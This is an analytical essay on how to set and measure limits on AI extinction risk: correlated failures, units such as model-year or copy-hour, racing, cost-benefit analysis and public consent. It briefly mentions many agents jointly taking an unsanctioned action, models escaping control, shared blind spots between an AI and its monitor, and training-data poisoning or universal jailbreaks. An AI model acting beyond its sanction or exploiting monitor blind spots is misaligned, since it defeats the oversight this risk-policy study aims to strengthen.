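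Insurers have studied this problem, which they call accumulation risk, because one event could lead many customers to claim at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80% of deployments depend on three model developers, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. An attacker could also hit many developers at once, for instance by planting harmful material in data they all use for training, or by finding a prompt that defeats the safeguards of every leading model. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss.

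Trout and colleagues also list three things that make simultaneous failures less likely. Developers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, most companies that build on these models keep another developer's model as a backup, and frequent updates keep flaws from lasting long. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when a model has already escaped human control.

If each system's risk is fixed, failures with a common cause are worse for an insurer than independent failures, but they make extinction less likely when any one failure would be fatal. Suppose an insurer has 20 customers who each have a 1% chance of a $10 million claim. Its expected cost is $2 million whether or not the claims are independent, but if the customers always fail together, it has a 1% chance of owing $200 million, which could bankrupt it. If each 1% were instead a chance of extinction,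 the total risk would be 18% with independent failures and only 1% with a common failure. Variety among AI models therefore protects the insurer, but it doesn't protect humanity if any one failure is fatal, unless it also makes the individual models safer or lets some of them limit the damage done by others.

Copies of one model are the extreme case, because they have the same flaws and can influence each other. In an investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, many of them copies of the same model, took part in the same unsanctioned action.

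Copies of an AI system do different jobs with different tools, so some of their risk is separate, and with enough copies even a small separate part matters. At a risk of one in a billion per copy-hour, 30,000 copies that always failed together would have a one in 114,000 chance of causing extinction in a year. If only 99% of the risk were common to all copies, the chance would be about 0.26%, or 300 times higher, because the remaining 1% would add up across all 30,000 copies.

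### Disasters that need more than one failure

Common causes raise the risk of a disaster that requires several failures at once. Suppose people could contain one escaped model but not two in the same year, and each of 20 models has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of escaping. If the escapes are independent, the chance of two or more in a year is about one in five billion. If half of each model's risk comes from a cause that would make all 20 escape together, that chance is about one in two million, roughly 2,600 times higher.

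The same applies to safeguards. A developer might use a second AI to watch the first and shut it down if it misbehaves. If each fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail on about one in 10,000. A monitor built from the same model as the AI it watches could easily have the same blind spots, so a developer who assumed independence might get an estimate 100 times too low. Adding up the estimates for separate models is cautious only if those estimates are right, and a regulator who added up such estimates for all 20 models would get a total that was also 100 times too low.

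Some failures may come from many agents reacting to one another rather than from any single model. Trout and colleagues call this systemic risk and distinguish it from common causes. In a bank run, each customer withdraws money because others are doing so, and the bank can collapse even though no single withdrawal would have harmed it. Large numbers of AI agents could set off a similar chain of reactions, and testing them one at a time might not reveal the danger. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people in the world are studying such failures full-time.

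### The third developer's excuse

Large risks don't add up even when they are independent. Take again the developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. They are all equally likely to get there first, and only the first such AI matters. It has a 10% chance of being safe. With n developers, the chance of extinction is:

P = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
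|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 89.9% | 0.6 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points of risk, or about 230 million expected deaths, which nobody would accept from a company if the other two didn't exist. That makes it a weak excuse to say that its participation hardly matters. The third position is also arbitrary, so any of the developers could claim it. If all three relied on that excuse, the risk would be 89.3%, whereas it would be zero if all three stopped. Each developer adds an average of 29.8 points, a third of the total, across every order in which they could have entered.

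The excuse also depends on the other developers' behaviour being fixed. At these odds, a developer that continues will probably die along with everyone else, so all three would be better off if they all stopped. For that they need an agreement they can trust, and a third developer makes such an agreement harder to reach and easier to break. If the third developer stopped, the other two might find it easier to stop too, and the risk could fall by much more than 2.9 points.

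When the risks are tiny, each developer adds almost as much to the total risk as it would if it were the only one. If each developer has a chance q of building an AI capable of killing everyone, the third adds (1 − q)² times as much as the first. That is 4% as much when q is 80%, 81% when q is 10%, and 99.9998% when q is one in a million. A developer whose risk is near Russell's limit therefore can't argue that it adds much less because others are taking risks too.

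A common cause can bring the excuse back, however small the risks are. In the beta-factor model with β at 90%, removing any one of the 20 models lowers the total risk by only 0.1 in a million. The 20 reductions add up to 2 in a million, but the total risk is 2.9 in a million, so no developer answers for the other 0.9. That part remains as long as anyone uses the flawed method. To remove it, a regulator would have to require every developer to fix the method or stop using it.

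### Systems that lower other risks

An AI system might also reduce the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose a model adds one in a million to the yearly risk of extinction, but also detects new diseases early, which lowers the yearly risk of a pandemic that kills everyone by two in a million. The model makes people safer overall, but a limit that counts only the danger from AI could forbid it.

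Protective effects are even harder to add up than risks. Suppose a model adds one in a million to the risk of extinction but removes two in a million by detecting diseases. Simple addition implies that 20 such models would reduce the risk by 20 in a million. But if they all detect the same diseases, the two in a million is removed only once, while each model still adds one in a million. Together they raise the risk by 18 in a million, although each would pass a test that compared it with a world without AI. To catch this, a regulator would have to test how each new model changes the risk given the models already in service, and only the first would pass.

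Protection against other AI systems works similarly. In the example with three developers, suppose the third is more careful and its AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Its entry would lower the chance of extinction from 86.4% to about 76%. A careful company that claims to lower the total risk would then be right, but only if the other developers didn't change what they do.

### Entrants that speed up a race

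The other developers would probably change what they do. If the careful developer's arrival made everyone hurry, its AI might have only a 20% chance of being safe, and each of the others' only 5%. The chance of extinction would then be 89.3%, higher than if the careful developer had stayed out, even though it could still truthfully say it was the most careful of the three.

Racing matters at small risks too. Suppose five developers each pose a risk of two in a billion per year, and a sixth enters with a risk of one in a billion. The five respond by cutting their testing, which raises each one's risk by a quarter. The total rises by 3.5 in a billion, from 10 to 13.5, and only 1 of that 3.5 comes from the sixth developer's models. Under a limit per developer, the other 2.5 would count against the companies that cut their testing. That is fair, since they chose to do it, but a regulator who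 looked only at the sixth developer's application would underestimate how much approving it would raise the total risk.

Speed could also have a benefit if safe and very capable AI would end other dangers. Suppose building such an AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, and success would remove another extinction risk of one in 10,000 per year. Waiting a year then adds a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, so the wait is worthwhile if a year of safety work brings the 1% below 0.99%. Someone who thinks a year of work would achieve more than that should want developers to slow down, unless they expect the other danger to be much greater than in this example.

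### What a limit on net risk would have to count

A regulator could try to include all of this by limiting net risk, meaning the change in the total probability of extinction from all causes if a system goes ahead. It would have to estimate:

- the danger from the system itself, including during training and internal use;
- how much of that danger has causes in common with systems already running;
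- how much the system lowers other extinction risks that nothing else is already lowering;
- how competitors would respond, and whether another company would build the same thing anyway.

It would also need a period, because the danger may come in the first year and the protection decades later.

A developer can estimate the first of these better than anyone else, though not well. It can't estimate the last without knowing its competitors' plans, and it profits if the estimates favour it. Its competitors would be no better as judges, because they would gain from keeping it out of the market. The remaining option is a public body with access to every developer's systems and plans, which would have to work across borders because the companies do. Even that body could never check its estimates against results, because nobody can tell whether a system prevented an extinction.

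The errors would also tend to favour approval. A regulator can subtract a large but speculative benefit from a poorly known risk and get a negative net risk, which would pass any limit. It would be safer to keep a limit on the danger from the system itself and allow credit for protection only as an exception. The public body would decide on the credit, using evidence that doesn't come only from the developer, and would grant it once for each danger reduced, however many systems were said to reduce it.

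## How far the answer moves and how to choose a unit

Several industries use one in a million as a limit on the risk to a single person, but with different units. EPA uses it for a lifetime, the British nuclear regulator for a year and American launch regulators for one launch. Applied to extinction in the reference case, the same number permits very different totals:

| One in a million for each | Expected extinctions per year | Probability within a year |
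|---|---|---|
| 70-year lifetime, all AI | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 1 in 70 million |
| Year, all AI | 10^-6 | 1 in a million |
| Developer, per year | 5 × 10^-6 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Model, per year | 2 × 10^-5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Model-hour | 0.18 | 16% |
| Copy-hour | 5,256 | Practically certain |

Nobody proposes the last reading, which would permit an extinction every 100 minutes on average. It only marks the end of the scale.

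The permitted rate rises by a factor of about 370 billion from the first row to the last. Nearly all of that comes from the 8,760 hours in a year and the 30,000 copies of each model. The factor between the lifetime and the model is only 1,400.

Whether the unit changes someone's verdict on AI depends on how large they think the risk is. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points due to AI. Spread evenly, 3% is about one in 2,500 per year. That is 20 times the limit per model and even further above the limits in the first three rows, so someone who accepts the forecast will find AI too dangerous by any of those four units and acceptable only by the hourly limits. But the unit does matter for someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 per year,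 which is twice the limit per developer and half the limit per model.

People disagree even more about how much risk to accept. Kent's limit for a particle collider was one in 10^15 per year. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Even when spread over 70 years, Aaronson's limit is about 290 billion times Kent's.

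### Working backwards from a fixed total

A regulator can also start with the total and calculate the limit for each unit. Russell's one in 100 million per year for all AI gives:

| Unit | Limit |
|---|---|
| 70-year lifetime, all AI | 7 × 10^-7 |
| Developer, per year | 2 × 10^-9 |
| Model, per year | 5 × 10^-10 |
| Model-hour | 5.7 × 10^-14 |
| Copy-hour | 1.9 × 10^-18 |

These limits all permit the same total in the reference case, but they permit different totals if the industry changes and the limits don't. The reference case has five developers, whereas *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The next table shows what each limit would permit with 16 developers, and after two other changes, as a multiple of Russell's limit.

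| Change | Developer | Model | Model-hour | Copy-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 developers | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Eight models per developer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300,000 copies per model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All three | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 64 |

The number of developers affects every column, but it is fairly easy to count and changes slowly, because training a leading model costs so much. The number of copies affects only the last column, but an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. A limit per developer is therefore the least likely of the four to go badly out of date, and a limit per copy-hour is the most likely.

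### Five requirements

A good unit for a limit on extinction risk would meet five requirements:

1. The permitted total stays the same when companies or models split or merge.
2. The limit covers the whole risk to everyone who bears it.
3. A regulator can hold somebody to it.
4. Somebody can check compliance.
5. The borrowed number keeps the meaning it had in its source industry.

No unit meets all five.

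| Unit | Unaffected by splitting | Covers the whole risk | Someone is responsible | Checkable | Keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, per year or lifetime | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developer, per year | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Roughly, for nuclear sites |
| Model, per year | No | No | Yes | Partly | Roughly, for reactors |
| Model-hour | No | No | Yes | Hours only | No |
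| Copy-hour | Yes | No | Yes | Hours only | Roughly, for flight hours |

The copy-hour works surprisingly well as a unit because splitting a company in two, or dividing a model's 30,000 copies between two versions, changes neither the number of copy-hours nor the permitted risk. It is also the closest match to aviation's flight hour. But it describes the risk from one copy, while everyone is exposed to all the copies at once.

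This is a conflict between the second requirement and the fifth. *Measure for measure* (Barnett, 2007) compares nine measures of airline safety, including yearly deaths per million citizens. Barnett finds that this is a poor measure of a traveller's risk because it includes people who don't fly. Everyone is exposed to extinction risk, so the same measure suits it well.

One could keep the purpose of the flight hour instead of its literal meaning. For a passenger, a flight hour is an hour of exposure to the one airplane that could kill her. The equivalent for AI is an hour of living with all AI systems together. A limit of one in a million per hour would then permit an annual risk of about 0.9%, and aviation's limit of one in a billion would permit an annual risk of one in 114,000. This reading is defensible, but it still changes the FAA's meaning, because the FAA's number applies to a single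 failure condition.

The second requirement also conflicts with the third. A limit on all AI tells people what risk they bear, but no single company controls that risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its policy protects society effectively only if other developers do as much. Companies also don't reliably add up their own risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety policies tend to judge each risk separately and often don't say how to judge the sum.

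Checking compliance is hard with every unit, because testers can measure what a model does but not its probability of causing extinction. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability limits, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use a risk limit to help decide which capabilities should trigger precautions, then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Even the simpler checks depend heavily on software. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human.

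Different limits can meet different requirements. A regulator could meet the first two by setting a yearly total for all AI, meet the third by giving each developer a share of that total, and partly meet the fourth by testing each model for dangerous capabilities. The fifth requirement, keeping the number's original meaning, is the one to give up, because that meaning is worth keeping only if it protects the people now at risk, and a limit per flight hour was not designed to protect everyone on Earth from 600,000 machines. But a regulator who gives it up can no longer justify the number by its use in aviation, and needs another reason for choosing it.

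### Whether the risk really grows with the unit

Barnett also offers a way to test a unit. Choosing a unit involves an assumption about where the risk comes from, and data can show whether that assumption is true. Using deaths per flight hour, for example, assumes that longer flights are more dangerous. But of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled American domestic jet flights between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, though the distance and flying time are nearly the same. Flight Safety Digest (2000) adds that a rate per hour can change because the average trip gets longer or shorter, even if safety does not change.

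The danger from AI may come mostly when a model with new abilities first goes into use. In that case, a release is like a take-off, and the number of releases matters more than the hours of use. If the danger comes instead from rare mistakes that can happen at any time, the hours matter more. There is no extinction data to decide between these, but developers could look at lesser failures, such as attempts to get around restrictions. If those were concentrated in the first days after each release, that would count against using hours as the unit.

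Less serious failures can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster, though. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the people on board fell by a factor of eight. In the data for 1987 to 2006, years with more accidents tended to have slightly lower death risk per flight. The number of incidents an AI developer reports each month may therefore not show how close it is to a catastrophe.

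### Risk per unit of benefit

Transport statistics often count deaths per passenger-kilometre, which compares the harm with the benefit to passengers. Barnett describes the usual measures of airline safety as cost-benefit ratios because nearly all of them divide accidents or deaths by some amount of flying.

The unit has to match the benefit. *Is driving really safer than flying?* (jefftk, 2012) quotes a comparison of 14.7 deaths per billion vehicle-miles for driving and 15.7 for airlines, which makes flying look slightly worse. But if an airliner carries 100 people and a car carries 1.5, flying is about 60 times safer per passenger-mile. *Is it safer to fly or drive?* (Evans, Frick and Schwing) criticises a popular comparison that overstates flying's advantage, 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air against 24 by road. The first figure counts passenger deaths per passenger-mile, while the second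 counts all deaths per vehicle-mile.

For AI, the benefit might be economic output, diseases cured or lives saved. A limit per life saved would have advantages over a limit per model or per hour. Splitting a model in two wouldn't raise the total risk allowed, faster chips wouldn't lower it, and a developer that found a safer way to save the same lives would do better under the limit.

Suppose that AI prevents a million deaths a year. If the limit is one expected death for each life saved, the permitted chance of extinction is one in 8,000 per year, or about 0.9% over 70 years. That counts only the eight billion people now alive. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If they all count equally, the permitted chance is one in 10 billion per year. So even with a unit of benefit, the choice of whether to count future people changes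 the answer by a factor of more than a million.

As with deployment hours, the benefit may also go mainly to a system's owners and customters, while everyone shares the risk. The total risk allowed would also have no ceiling, so if AI became ten times as useful, it could be ten times as dangerous. A country can accept this for transport because it survives the extra road deaths and can enjoy the extra travel. Extinction would leave no one to benefit, so risk per unit of benefit is better suited to comparing two ways of doing the same job than to deciding how much total extinction risk to allow.

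### Cost-benefit analysis instead of a limit

An economist might reply that nobody needs a borrowed target. Society could compare the costs and benefits of each decision directly, and the question of the unit would disappear. Jones provides the most developed calculation of this kind, although he asks how much to spend on reducing the risk rather than whether to accept it. If s is the share of income to spend, his condition is:

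s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, is assumed to be at least 0.01. The calculation uses a risk of 1% and values a person's remaining life at about 180 times their yearly consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by these two figures gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income. With the full set of baseline assumptions, the answer rises to 15.8%. According to Gilson (2026), the average over many simulations is slightly above 8%, but in about a third of them the best amount is zero, either because the risk is negligible or because spending doesn't reduce it.

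The same method can test a borrowed target. At $10 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to each person. If all AI together carried that risk for a year, AI would be worth having if it made the average American more than $10 better off. At Russell's one in 100 million, the gain would only need to exceed ten cents. A 1% gain in income, about $850, would justify a one-off risk of about one in 12,000.

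Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive doesn't support limits as strict as Russell's. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. He warned then that his results were neither predictions nor prescriptions (Stanford GSB, 2024). The $10 million figure rests largely on how people trade money against small risks to themselves, so it may be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent everyone dying at once.

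Cost-benefit analysis meets the first requirement. When a developer splits a release into two halves, each with half the risk and half the benefit, both halves pass if the whole release would have passed. But the analysis still needs a unit. Jones's model has one representative person who gets all the benefits, bears all the risk and decides how much to spend over about ten years, so its unit is all AI over the dangerous period.

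In practice, separate companies make the decisions, and they receive much of the profit from their models but bear only a small part of the harm. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each company leads to a bad result for all. Each company thinks that the others will continue even if it slows down, and that it might be safer than they are. They could all do a careful cost-benefit analysis and still create far more risk than Jones's single decision-maker would accept.

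British safety law offers a compromise between a fixed limit and cost-benefit analysis. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, risk above an upper threshold is unacceptable. Below the threshold, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further precautions would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. Critics find this vague, but it uses each method for a suitable purpose. For AI, the upper threshold could be a yearly limit on total risk, and cost-benefit analysis could be used to determine how far below it developers should go.

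### Whether people have to agree

Häggström considers the present risk from AI unacceptable, partly because developers haven't asked the people who bear it. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Sam Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake in the release of GPT-5. Jacob Coxon made a similar accusation when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Ghaffary reports.

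Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He wouldn't object to a one in 10^30 chance that a model ends civilisation, since crossing the street probably carries a larger one. He gives weight to expected deaths, but won't rely on them alone because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He declines to name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.

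He acknowledges that the usual medical rule of informed consent doesn't work here. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affects the whole world, but without a veto, some people have to bear a risk they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

Collective consent has been tried on a smaller scale. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) report in *Science, Values, and Risk* that companies in the United States applied to build 81 hazardous-waste facilities in the 1980s and built only six. Some state governments tried to overrule local opposition, which often led to court cases and further delay. Kunreuther and Slovic favour letting communities investigate a proposal, negotiate its terms and refuse it if they choose, and cite evidence that this makes agreement more likely. But a company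 that one town turns away can try another, whereas a country that votes against a risk of extinction is still exposed to it if another country goes ahead.

A unit is still needed when people consent to the risk, because voters have to know what they are agreeing to. Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that if Altman treated a 2% risk as acceptable for GPT-5, the same figure would presumably apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases, which takes 21 months in the reference case. A fair ballot question would give the total risk and the period it covers.

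If voters refused, no calculation would be needed, but if they agreed, they would still need a limit to hold developers to what they had accepted. Banerjee and Raju use a similar order in their method for single AI systems, where an organisation has to check that a use is permitted before it sets a risk budget.

### The charge of convenient choice

Advocates can pick a unit to suit the conclusion they want. A critic of AI companies can demand a limit of one in a million per lifetime for all AI, and a company can offer one in a million per model. Both can point to a respected regulator that uses one in a million, but the company's limit permits 1,400 times as much risk. Similarly, Traveller's *Air travel safety* observes that airlines prefer to count deaths per kilometre, which makes flying look best, although passengers would rather know their chance of surviving a trip.

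AI companies have mostly avoided the issue by not stating an acceptable probability. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks leave open the question "How safe is safe enough?", which nuclear engineers had to address decades ago. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's policy 0% on both consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk and justifying departures from other industries' norms.

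The capability thresholds that companies state are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause. The same model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in 2026. These differences make it hard for outsiders to check a company's claim that it is as careful as its competitors.

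Some researchers doubt that a neutral choice exists. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that there is often no right way to present a risk, and that the people affected should help decide how to present it. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, writes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". By contrast, Barnett denies that people are free to choose whichever measure of air safety they like, though he concedes that every measure is imperfect.

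Barnett is right about much of the problem. It can be worked out by arithmetic whether a limit rises when a company splits in two, or whether it leaves out most of the risk people face, and a critic and a company would get the same answer. That is enough to reject the model and the copy-hour as units for the total. Kunreuther and Slovic are right about the rest, including how high the total should be and how much future generations count.

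Someone accused of choosing a flattering unit can respond by showing that the conclusion holds in several units. Travel Agent Central's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks* describes an American aviation report that compared ways of travelling per passenger-mile, trip, hour, year and lifetime, and found flying safest every time. People who accept the Metaculus forecast can similarly say that the risk from AI exceeds one in a million per lifetime, year, developer or model. But this defence works only for comparisons. A regulator who has to set a limit must choose one level, and averaging the results from good and bad units wouldn't help.

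It also matters who chooses, and when. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They admit that this also gives the company more reason to produce a low risk estimate, and they regard government regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit. Under Levy and Perl's certification scheme, a second test can overturn the first because the standard is public and hasn't changed.

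A common unit would remove most of the remaining advantage. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose the extra harm expected per year because of AI. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm it would do, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They calculated illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons. Expected harm would be a poor unit for extinction, because a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies would count the same as 8,000 certain deaths.

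The common unit could be the yearly probability of extinction from all AI combined. Anyone who proposed a limit in another unit would have to convert it and publish the numbers of developers, models and copies they used. The critic would then be asking for one in 70 million per year and the company for one in 50,000, and neither could present its number as simply the standard other industries use.
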